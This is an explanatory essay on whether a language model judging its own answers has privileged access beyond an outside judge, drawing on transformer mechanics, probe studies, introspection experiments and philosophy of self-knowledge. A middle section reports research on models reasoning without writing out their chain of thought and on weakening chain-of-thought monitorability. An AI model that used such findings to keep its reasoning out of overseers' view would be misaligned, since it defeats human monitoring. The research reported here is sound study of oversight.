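# Does a language model judging its own output know anything an outside judge does not?

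## What a model has to go on when it judges its own output

People often ask large language models to evaluate text as well as produce it. A developer may have a model check its own solution to a maths problem, put a percentage on its confidence in an answer, or pick the best of its own drafts. Some training methods use the model's own grades as the reward for training its next version. A self-judgement is a model's evaluation of its own output. An external judge is a different model, a trained classifier or a person that evaluates that output.

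Suppose a user asks a model what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The model answers "1494", and when the user asks whether that is right, it says yes. It may have judged the answer using what it had learned about fifteenth-century diplomacy, as a second model or a historian would. But its verdict might also reflect how it produced the answer. It may have given 1494 a much higher probability than any other year, or it may have given almost as much to 1479, the year of an earlier treaty between the two crowns. The printed answer looks the same either way. A system has privileged access to its own states if it can learn about them in a way that an outsider with the same public evidence cannot use, or can use only less reliably. The question is whether the model's "yes" relies on such access.

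### From text to activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. The weights store whatever the model has retained about subjects such as treaties or algebra. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, which consists of the instructions, the question, and everything either party has written since.

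Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For every token in the context, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score for every token it could write next, and a sampling rule picks one. The model then appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026).

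Each layer also uses information from earlier tokens through two vectors per token, a key and a value, which it computes from that token's hidden state. Recomputing them at every step would be slow, so the server caches them. By the time the model has written "1494", the cache holds a large numerical record of how the model processed the question and the answer. That record is still there when the user asks "Is that right?", so if the model has information an outside judge lacks, the cache seems the obvious place for it.

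### Where something private could sit

A model that judges its own output uses the same weights that produced it, so it has the same stored facts and the same gaps. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) present the sceptical case in *Generalized Correctness Models*. A judge estimates the probability that response $r$ to query $q$ is correct, and there is no obvious reason why the estimate should improve because the judge's weights also produced $r$. Any model trained on enough text can store the date of a treaty, for example, but another model may lack information about how firmly this one stores it. Shared weights can also hurt, because if training left the wrong year in them, the same error can produce both the answer and the judge's approval of it.

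The cache looks more promising, but in a standard transformer it adds nothing to the text and the weights taken together. At the bottom of the stack, a token's hidden state is a vector looked up in a table. Every higher layer computes its state from the states one layer down, at the same position and earlier ones, using frozen weights. Nothing else enters. With $W$ for the weights and $x_1,\dots,x_p$ for the tokens up to position $p$, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is therefore

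$$h_p^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(W, x_1, \dots, x_p),$$

and keys and values are fixed projections of it. Chance plays a part in choosing which token comes next, but once the token is on the page the states follow. Write $C$ for the whole cache and $Y$ for any fact of interest, such as whether the answer is correct. Then $I(C; Y \mid W, x_1,\dots,x_t) = 0$, which means that someone who has the weights and the full text learns nothing further about $Y$ from being handed the cache.

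Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six models, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They discarded the cache, recomputed everything from scratch, and generated 30 tokens, taking the most likely token each time. Every token matched the run with the cache. They also found that in layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, rebuilding the keys requires each token's position within the window, which is a minor bookkeeping detail. The models are small by current standards, but the argument depends on the architecture rather than on size.

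Commercial servers routinely rely on the same fact when they reuse cache entries from one request for another that begins with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with a machine-checked proof that every reusable cache entry equals the value recomputed from the tokens alone.

On ordinary servers the match is only approximate. Computers round, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digits, and servers change the order of additions with their load. Qin and colleagues had a model write a response, then fed the same text back in and compared the next-token scores at each point. With Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a widely used serving program, in its default mode, 53 of 384 comparisons agreed to the last bit. On their own server, which fixes the order of operations, all 384 did. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise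 reports identical results from repeated runs when the chip type, the software, the number format of the weights and the division of work between chips stay the same. Rounding differences can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks, but there is no reason to expect them to indicate whether 1494 is the right year.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this recoverability to check whether a company selling access to a model really runs the model it advertises. Their verifier holds the advertised model's weights, reads the prompt and the finished output in a single pass, and obtains the scores and activations at every position. They also point out that matching activations prove "reconstructability" but do not show who wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text by hand, run the model over it, and report activations that match perfectly.

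If someone types "1494" into the model's turn of the conversation, the model ends up in the same states as if it had generated the digits itself. It may assign a low probability to some token, which is evidence about whether it wrote the text, but a copy of the model reading the transcript has the same evidence. Any ordinary advantage in judging the answer would therefore come from having the weights, and a copy given the full transcript would share it. An outsider without the weights would not, and for a closed commercial model that means nearly everyone except the developer.

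A model judging its own output may also be able to read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Many models write out such a chain of thought, and companies often withhold it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what vendors documented in May 2026, reports that Anthropic returned this text in full, in summary or not at all, with omission the default for some of its models, while OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. A model whose context still contains "1479 or 1494? probably the later one" has more to go on than an outside judge who sees only "1494". The model loses this advantage if the judge is given the reasoning, or if the server drops the reasoning from the model's context before the next turn.

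That leaves the chance draws. In a common sampling method, which Karvonen and colleagues describe, the server adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \,(s_i + T g_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature (how much randomness the operator wants) and $g_i$ is a random number generated from a seed. The model never receives the $g_i$. Only the winning token goes back into the context. An auditor who has the seed can replay the draw, and in their tests over 98% of tokens then came out the same, so on this channel an outsider with the server's log has *more* than the model. It is also an empty channel for judging correctness. Once the token is known, the noise that helped to select it has no further bearing on whether it is true.

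### What a fresh context removes

Many experiments give a model its earlier output as text in a new conversation, without the exchange that produced it. This removes the earlier instructions, any written reasoning, and the marking of the answer as the model's own turn. It also changes the activations, because each hidden state depends on the preceding text, which is now different.

A model keeps the same weights when it judges its answer in a fresh context. If the experimenter repeats the question, the model can process it again and retrieve the answer, presumably with about the same difficulty as before. A fresh context is therefore a poor way to cut a model off from information that only it has. If the verdict changes between the original conversation and a fresh one, the cause is something in the transcript or in how the conversation presents the answer. Testing whether the weights give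 an advantage requires giving a different model the same context.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

How much an outside judge misses depends on how much of the model's reasoning appears in the text. For some years models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a judge who could read the chain of thought had a fair record of how the model reached its answer, but that record is becoming less complete.

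In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research had models answer without writing out their reasoning (their chain of thought, or "CoT"). The researchers measured how long people typically take to do tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. That time was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

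GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is well above that line. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave it maths problems to solve without written working. Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had got beyond about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a separate analysis of a broader set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. This estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The analysts therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without that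 assumption, the estimate for short-answer tasks was 150 minutes. A reader objected that the result depends mostly on this assumption, which seems right, but the assumption lowers the estimate, and even the low end of the range is more than double the figure for GPT-5.5.

In the same analysis, the analysts appended filler to competition maths problems, counting from 1 up to 500, and Astra's accuracy without written reasoning rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. The filler contains nothing about the problem, so the extra tokens most likely helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute, with results that exist only as activations.

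Nobody seems to have intended models to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that Astra does so less often than earlier models and that the company had not intended this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the ability to reason without writing partly to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text after its first stage of training. Developers want lower perplexity anyway. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives the example of looped transformers, which run the same layers over a token several times. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what goes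 into the chain of thought, so the chain of thought may be a less reliable record than it was. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let outsiders monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

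Unwritten reasoning gives the run that produced an answer no advantage over a copy of the same model, because the reasoning is still a function of text and weights, and the copy can rebuild it. It does put an external judge with different weights at a greater disadvantage, since that judge now sees only the answer to a 40-minute problem, where it used to see the working. None of these studies tested whether the model itself can use its unwritten steps when someone later asks "Is that right?"

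### The basic test

To test whether a model judges its own output more accurately than an outsider does, researchers give both the same evidence, ask both for the same prediction, and score both against the same fact about the model, typically whether its answer to a given question was correct. The outsider's arm of the experiment is called the cross-model control.

Scoring needs some care, because a lazy judge can look good. In the data of Xiao and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 78.8% of the questions in one large exam-style test correctly, so a judge that approves everything it writes is right 78.8% of the time while telling good answers from bad not at all. The usual remedy is AUC, the probability that a judge's score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge that approves everything gets 0.5. Self-advantage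 is then the difference

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{self}} - \max_j \text{AUC}_j,$$

with $j$ running over the external judges. Taking the best of them matters, since beating a weak outsider proves little.

A comparison that looks fair can mislead when one judge is more able than the other. Xiao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness. When the judge could see the answer being judged, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Looking only at Qwen's answers would have suggested that Qwen had an advantage in judging itself. The researchers attributed Qwen's better predictions of Llama's correctness to its knowing more of the answers (it scored 83.5% on the exam questions, against Llama's 78.3%). They therefore ran a second version in which the judge sees only the question and predicts whether the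 named model will get it right. Knowing the answer helps a judge much less in this version, so any information a model has about its own reliability would be easier to detect.

The outside judge can be a probe instead of a whole model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. The standard version computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $h$ and converts it to a probability, $\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three mid-sized models as each read a question, before it answered. Each probe predicted whether a given target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own hidden states or those of another model. The researchers think of a hidden state as having a public part, which any competent reader of the question could compute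 (its topic, its difficulty), and a private part specific to the model, such as whether it could recall the fact. Only the private part can give the probe trained on the target's own states a lasting advantage.

They also found a reason private information could go unnoticed. The three models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts whether Llama will succeed also predicts fairly well whether Qwen will, without using anything from Qwen. They therefore scored the same probes again on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They found a modest self-advantage on factual questions, which the full test sets had mostly hidden, and none on mathematical ones.

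It is easy to read too much into results like these, because "does the model know whether it is right?" combines questions that need different experiments. A probe can settle whether the information is in the model's states at all. But a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples that researchers supply, and it may find a pattern that plays no part in what the model goes on to write. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warn that drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network requires care.

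A model might have information about its own output without using it in its verdict. For example, it might carry a clear internal sign that it is unsure of an answer such as 1494 and still say "yes" as readily as it says yes to everything. Finding out whether the verdict uses the information requires testing whether it follows the internal signal, preferably by changing the signal and seeing whether the report changes. Concept injection applies this idea by adding a vector for some concept to the model's activations and checking whether the model reports it.

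The third question is whether an outsider could have got the information anyway, and only the cross-model control addresses it. If an outsider reading the same question does equally well, the model has shown no privileged access, even if its verdicts are excellent and depend on its hidden states. Introspection here means, roughly, learning about one's own states by a route other than the public evidence. It requires a yes to the first two questions and a no to this one.

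The probes of Ashuach and colleagues provide evidence on whether a model's internal states hold a signal about its correctness and whether outsiders can get it, but not on whether the model's verdicts use it. Xiao and colleagues compared trained judgements with an outsider's and did not examine the model's internal states. If a model only ties with an outsider in such a comparison, its states may hold no private information about its correctness, or they may hold some that its verdict doesn't use.

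## What first-person authority is, and what would count as it in a model

If a woman says that she has a headache, or that she thinks it will rain, other people normally take her word for it. Philosophers call this first-person authority, and most of them trace it to some advantage she has in knowing her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two ideas usually grouped as privileged access. One is security, meaning that her beliefs about her own mind are less likely to be wrong than her beliefs about other things. The other is method, meaning that she can learn about her own mind in a way nobody else can. Either can hold without the other, since a private method might work badly, and a public one might work better for her because she has more evidence.

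On a minority view, often attributed to Wittgenstein, first-person authority is a convention of conversation. Someone who replies "No, you don't" to "I believe it's raining" has misunderstood how such conversations go, whatever the speaker knows about herself. People could follow the same convention with a chatbot that says it is sure of its answer, but that wouldn't show whether the chatbot has any advantage in judging itself.

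### How strong a privilege

Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, complained that philosophers argued for and against privileged access without saying how much privilege they meant. He started from the textbook analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. His varieties of privileged access differ in which of these conditions guarantees which others.

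| Variety | What it guarantees about a person's current mental states |
|---|---|
| Infallibility | If she believes she is in a state, she knows it, so she cannot be wrong |
| Omniscience | If she is in a state, she knows it |
| Indubitability | If she believes she is in a state, nobody can have grounds for doubting that she knows it |
| Incorrigibility | If she believes she is in a state, nobody else can show that she is mistaken |
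| Truth-sufficiency | If she is in a state, she would be justified in believing so |
| Self-warrant | If she believes she is in a state, she is justified, though she may be wrong |

Each claim also requires that nobody else be in the same position. Alston then varied the strength of "cannot", from logical impossibility to what is usually the case, and arrived at 34 versions.

The strongest versions face obvious counterexamples once they cover beliefs and desires. Alston gives the example of a mother who keeps her daughter at home so that the girl won't grow into a rival, but who sincerely says that she only wants to protect her. The mother has a desire she does not know about, she believes she has a motive she lacks, and other people may be able to show this. Alston thought self-warrant was the easiest version to defend. He also described a weaker claim for anyone who found even that too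 strong, that people just happen to be more reliable about their own current states than others are.

Experiments on models can test only this modest version. A positive self-advantage would not mean that the model cannot be wrong or that nobody could correct it.

Alston noted that being unable to doubt something is no advantage in itself, since small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken. He added that being unable to doubt our beliefs about ourselves would give us no special claim to knowledge if the cause were "an irresistible partiality to one's own case". A model that approves everything it writes is in much the same position.

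He also considered whether self-knowledge is special because nothing comes between a mental state and the belief about it. He dropped this criterion because, in 1971, nobody knew what causal steps led from a desire to the belief that one has it. Researchers who have a language model's weights can record every activation between its answer and its verdict on that answer. They may not understand the recordings, but they can at least investigate causal questions about self-reports by experiment.

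### Knowing what one thinks and knowing whether it is true

A speaker has first-person authority over "I think the treaty dates from 1494" but not over "The treaty dates from 1494," because a historian can correct the date without disputing that the speaker believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) likewise requires, as a minimum condition, that introspection produce judgements about one's own mind and not, at least directly, about anything outside it.

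When a user asks a model whether the date it gave for a treaty between Spain and Portugal is correct, the question is mostly about the treaty, and the model has no more authority than anyone else who has read about it. If the user asks "Did you mean 1494 or 1497?", the question is about the model, and its answer might carry special weight.

There is a link between the two kinds of question, though. Whether a model recalled the date firmly or picked it over a close rival is a fact about the model, and it may also be evidence about whether the date is right. A quiz contestant's feeling of certainty is useful to her teammates if she is right more often when she feels certain. Write $Y$ for whether the answer is correct, $E$ for the evidence an outsider has, and $S$ for the model's internal state. Access to $S$ can improve the verdict only if

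$$P(Y \mid E, S) \neq P(Y \mid E)$$

in at least some cases, which means that $S$ must carry information about the truth that $E$ lacks. Philosophical accounts of self-knowledge deal with whether a model could use $S$ at all, and have almost nothing to say about whether $S$ carries such information.

Some beliefs about oneself come from outside sources rather than introspection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who comes to believe she is angry because a normally reliable friend accuses her of it. The friend is lying, so the belief is false, but her introspection didn't fail because she never introspected. A model might likewise say that it is unreliable about dates because its training text included complaints that chatbots get dates wrong. The model could well be right, but anyone else could learn the same thing from that text.

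### Looking inward

One account treats self-knowledge as a kind of perception. Locke wrote of an "internal Sense", and the philosopher David Armstrong revived the idea in the 1960s as a self-scanning process in the brain. The scanner takes a mental state and produces a belief about it. The state and the belief are separate and linked only by cause and effect, so the scanner can be reliable without being perfect. Armstrong and William Lycan, another defender of the view, thought that conscious experience itself depends on such monitoring.

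The main attraction of this view is that it makes self-knowledge an ordinary causal process, so psychologists can look for the mechanism. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple one that copies the content of a belief, puts "I believe that" in front, and stores the result as a new belief. They argued that this mechanism is separate from the ability to work out what other people think. In their reading of the evidence, autistic people have difficulty working out what others think but describe their own mental states well, while people with schizophrenia show the opposite pattern. If that reading is right, it is good evidence that there are two mechanisms.

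Sydney Shoemaker objected that if inner sense works like eyesight, the causal link between a mental state and awareness of it could break. There could then be a rational creature who is "self-blind", with ordinary beliefs and pains and the concepts of both, but no way to detect its own except by watching what it does. Shoemaker thought such a creature impossible because it would sometimes have good evidence that it was raining and also good evidence, from its own odd behaviour, that it did not believe so. It would then say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", which no rational creature would say. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational creature can know its own beliefs, it may still know them through inner sense.

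A language model with an inner sense would have a circuit that measures how close the runner-up came to beating 1494 and feeds this into the model's verdict on its answer. The model should then judge its answers better than an outsider can wherever a close runner-up predicts error. Researchers should also be able to disable the circuit, leaving a model that answers as well as before but can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones. Shoemaker's argument gives little reason to rule out such a self-blind model, because it concerns rational creatures, and a model can produce good answers without being rational in that sense.

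But the copying mechanism would not be enough. Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich do not explain how a person can tell how strong a belief is. Copying "the treaty dates from 1494" into "I believe that the treaty dates from 1494" leaves out the strength of the belief, which a grader needs.

Armstrong also accepted that one person's scanner could in principle be connected to another person's mind. This can't yet be done with people, but a probe trained on a model's hidden states does something close to it. On the inner-sense account, then, a model's privileged access to its own states would depend on how it is connected to them, and researchers with access to the activations could come to share that privilege.

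### Interpreting oneself

Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people find out about themselves in much the same way they find out about others. A person has more evidence about herself, because she is always present to observe her own behaviour and can overhear her silent monologues, but Ryle thought this made at most a difference of degree. In 2011 Peter Carruthers proposed a psychological basis for this idea, a single "mindreading" system that evolved for understanding others and that people also use on themselves. It works from what they see, hear and feel, including their own inner speech, and from what they know of the situation.

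The best argument for this view comes from what beliefs and desires are. In Krista Lawlor's example, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her head. She doesn't yet know whether she wants a second child. Wanting one partly consists in being disposed to act and feel in certain ways, and she can't observe all of that just by looking inward. She may have to imagine holding a newborn, notice that the thought makes her happy, and infer that she wants another child.

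The main difficulty is that most cases seem unlike Katherine's. People rarely have to gather evidence to learn that they believe it is Tuesday, and someone who did would be treating herself as she would a stranger. Ryle himself allowed for "twinges" and silent soliloquies that nobody else can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no prominent account now denies that knowing oneself differs in some way from knowing others.

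This view gives the clearest prediction about a model that grades its own answer. An equally able judge should do just as well if it reads the same text, including the chain of thought, which is the closest thing a model has to a silent monologue. Any remaining gap should depend on the judge's ability, regardless of who wrote the answer. Xiao and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether either model's answers were correct.

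### Looking at the world

Gareth Evans pointed out that people often answer questions about their beliefs without thinking about themselves. A person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war thinks about armies and alliances, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency because she looks through her belief to the thing it is about.

Alex Byrne turned the observation into the rule "if P, believe that you believe that P". A person can follow this rule only if she takes P to be true, and in that case she does believe it. Her conclusion that she believes P is therefore true even when P is false. The rule works for her even though the fact that it is snowing is no evidence about what anyone believes. It fails for other people's beliefs, because snow outside does not show that a neighbour believes it is snowing. Byrne thus explains, without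 positing an inner scanner, why self-knowledge is secure and why a person can't know anyone else's beliefs in the same way.

A model could follow this rule perfectly and still be useless as a judge of its own answers. It would say "I believe that" after every answer and be right each time about what it believes. Because it approves every answer, its reports would predict correctness no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. To do better, it would have to reconsider when the treaty was signed, and another model that knew as much history could do that equally well. Critics also doubt that Byrne's rule extends to beliefs held with less than full confidence, which are the beliefs that matter most here.

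The standard objection is that considering a question can change one's mind about it. Gertler (2011) argues in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* that the method may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. A woman who had no view about a third world war may form one while working out her reply. She then learns what she thinks now, but perhaps nothing about what she thought before the question.

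This objection affects how to interpret a model's corrections of its own answers. Asking "Is that right?" starts a new computation, which need not resemble the one that produced "1494". If the model now says "Sorry, it was 1479", it may not have been unsure the first time. The correction can still be useful, since a model may be better at checking an answer than at producing it, but it is poor evidence about how the model arrived at the first answer.

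### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran accepts Evans's observation but explains it differently. When someone asks a person what she believes or intends, she typically weighs the reasons and makes up her mind. Her authority is like that of someone making a decision, whereas Armstrong's account would treat her as a well-placed witness. Moran argues that nobody could think rationally without assuming that her beliefs respond to her reasons, so a person is entitled to say what she believes by considering what there is reason to believe. This also explains why it is odd to learn about one's own beliefs only from a therapist. The therapist may be right, but the patient is reporting the belief as she might report someone else's.

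Moran has to explain why this amounts to knowledge. To know where a dog is, a person needs a belief that depends on where the dog is. Having control over a belief is different from having information about it. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (Gertler, 2018) defends the rival view that self-knowledge rests on empirical grounds, against the complaint that this makes people spectators of their own thinking. Lucy O'Brien adds that Moran demands too much, since people can say what they believe without understanding how deliberation works.

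It is far from clear that a language model makes up its mind in Moran's sense. If it does, then answering "Yes, 1494" commits it to that answer. The model would have authority over what its answer is, as an author does over which draft is final, but not over whether the answer is right. A user who asked three times and got "yes" each time would have learned that the model was committed to 1494, but she would not have three pieces of evidence that 1494 is right.

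A self-report can also be accurate because the speaker is committed to making it true. Victoria McGeer notes that people who describe themselves as vegetarian or brave tend to act in ways that fit the description. A model that predicts what it will do next, and has access to that prediction, might be accurate in the same way, by acting as it predicted.

Two other accounts matter less here. Acquaintance theorists, following Bertrand Russell, hold that people are directly aware of sensations such as pain, which are exactly as they seem. An answer, by contrast, can seem correct and be wrong. Expressivists compare saying "I'm in pain" to wincing, which comes directly from the pain without any judgement about it. A model's "I'm not certain" might come just as directly from a close contest between two dates, without the model examining the contest, and a reader could still learn something from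 it.

None of these accounts has to explain every case. Some philosophers now think that people use several methods and switch between them, and a model might too.

### The observers who guessed as well as the subjects

The best-known evidence for the interpretive view comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

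This shows that people can be wrong about why they did something, but not that outsiders would do as well. Another of the studies included a version of that comparison. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving. Students whose copies lacked it then read it separately and guessed what effect it would have had. Their guesses were very close to the other group's reports, so having read the scene with the description didn't make students better at judging its effect.

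In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, people rating a job applicant's flexibility did not realise how much their ratings were influenced by hearing that she had spilled coffee at the interview. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjects' accounts of what influenced their behaviour closely matched what outside observers supposed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories about what affects people. Comparing subjects with observers is equivalent to the cross-model control used for language models, and here it showed a self-advantage of about zero.

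Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests, partly because they limited it to the causes of attitudes and behaviour. They thought that people could know the attitudes themselves, and their current sensations, with "near certainty". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson narrowed it further in 2002, writing that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes lie in the conscious self, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases.

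Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the statistical tests were the wrong ones. A reanalysis of the job-applicant study found clear evidence that subjects did have some access. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon took a more constructive approach by modelling how people generate reports on their own mental processes and using the model to work out when those reports are reliable (Von Eckhardt 2017, *Introspection, psychology of*). They favoured having people think aloud while solving a problem, or report immediately afterwards.

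Subjects and observers tied because both were mostly wrong, and Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected subjects to be wrong. By their own account, though, their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. A tie at such low accuracy suggests that people lack access to those particular causes, but it is weak evidence about questions that someone can answer well. Although the article received much attention, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, found no experimental programme continuing its work.

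Applied to a model, these findings give the most reason to distrust its answer to "Why did you say 1494?" and little reason to distrust its answer to "What date did you give?" Its answer to "How sure are you?" falls somewhere in between, because confidence is a present state, but people may also infer it from cues such as how familiar a topic feels.

### Three definitions for machines

Researchers who test models need a definition of introspection that does not depend on settling what beliefs or experiences are. In 2025, Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a deliberately undemanding one: a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the description. They asked Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether their sampling temperature, the setting that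 controls how random a model's output is, was high or low. A model seemed to answer correctly by judging from the sentence it had written, and they counted this as introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the reading when she wakes, and she correctly says that she has a fever. Her internal state caused the reading and the reading caused her report, so the report satisfies the definition, although anyone in the room could have read the thermometer and reached the same conclusion. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any process that uses the same or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the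 situation. The process can still make mistakes.

They then repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature in the same response. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The researchers ran every combination three times at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

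The wording of the request affected the models' reports far more than the temperature did. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the invented creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have been judging how wild the sentence sounded, not how random the sampling had been.

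In a second experiment, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and of 1.5 or above, and showed them to all four models with a description of the original request. The judge was therefore sometimes the model that had written the sentence and sometimes a different one. The models' original judgements of themselves were no more accurate than judgements by other models, and a model shown its own sentence in the second experiment had no advantage either. Accuracy was no better than chance throughout.

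This is reasonable evidence against the elephant example, but a weak test of introspection in general. Temperature acts on the scores after the network has computed them, so the network never receives it as an input. The model can only infer it from traces in the text, such as tokens to which it would have given a low probability. A model's own weights should help it a little in spotting these traces, but one short sentence contains few of them. The comparison with later judges also put the self-judgements at a disadvantage. The models produced their self-judgements at the temperature under test, so their verdicts on high-temperature sentences were themselves highly random, while the later judges all ran at temperature 0. The comparison between same-model and different-model judges avoids this problem and showed no difference, but all the judges did equally badly, as in the stockings study.

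Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* objects to the undemanding definition on philosophical grounds. She groups that definition with a proposal by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish that a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way it can use to control its behaviour. She argues that this would cover self-regulation in many systems that plainly do not introspect. She also draws on Shoemaker's point that a person who feels pain cannot be right that someone is in pain but wrong about who. A model that infers a temperature from a sentence can make this kind of mistake, because the sentence would support the same conclusion about any system that had written it. Zakharova's most general objection is that a model has no lasting subject whose states it could know. That would count against calling anything a model does introspection, but it doesn't affect whether the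 model judges its answers more accurately than an outsider does.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that privileged access is necessary for introspection but argue that it is not enough. Everything a model does depends on its hidden states. When it labels a film review as positive, it uses an internal representation of the review's sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. They therefore also require what they call second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as one that the answer was a guess. They compare this to computer programs. Any program uses values stored in memory, but some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

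Accurate reports alone cannot show that a model meets this condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some activation passes a threshold. The rule could be right nearly every time without monitoring anything as a state of the system. They apply the same reasoning to Felix Binder and colleagues' finding that models can learn to predict their own behaviour better than another model can. A model might do this by running through what it would do, without representing any fact about itself. Singh and colleagues want experiments in which a model that monitors its own states would give different reports from one that does not, and ultimately evidence about the model's internal organisation.

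### One answer under each definition

Suppose a model gave 1494 a probability of 55% and 1479 a probability of 40%, answered 1494, and then told the user it wasn't very sure. Its statement is accurate, but whether it is introspection depends on how the model came to make it.

The model may have written "1494, I think" because the two dates were almost equally likely, and then read its own "I think" when the user asked how sure it was. In that case, the near-tie caused the hedge and the hedge caused the report, so the report meets Comşa and Shanahan's definition. Song and colleagues would not count the report, because anyone can read "I think" just as easily, and it fails Singh and colleagues' test of privileged access for the same reason.

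Now suppose the answer was a bare "1494" and some circuit makes the model say "not very sure" whenever the gap between the top two candidates is small. Comşa and Shanahan would again count this report. Song and colleagues would too, provided no outsider could do as well with as little computation. Singh and colleagues would not, because this is just their threshold rule. They would want the model to represent the answer as a near-guess and be able to use that fact for other purposes, such as deciding to look up the date.

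Under the definition of Song and colleagues, a model can stop introspecting although nothing in it has changed, which is awkward. This happens if the developer already records activations and trains a probe that reads off the gap with little computation, because an outsider can then match the model. It is also unclear whether a copy of the model counts as an outsider, since a copy could reach the same verdict from the transcript with no more computation than it takes to process the text again. If copies count, the most a model could gain over an outsider is a small saving in computation. Song and colleagues use different models as the outsiders in their experiment, which seems the sensible reading.

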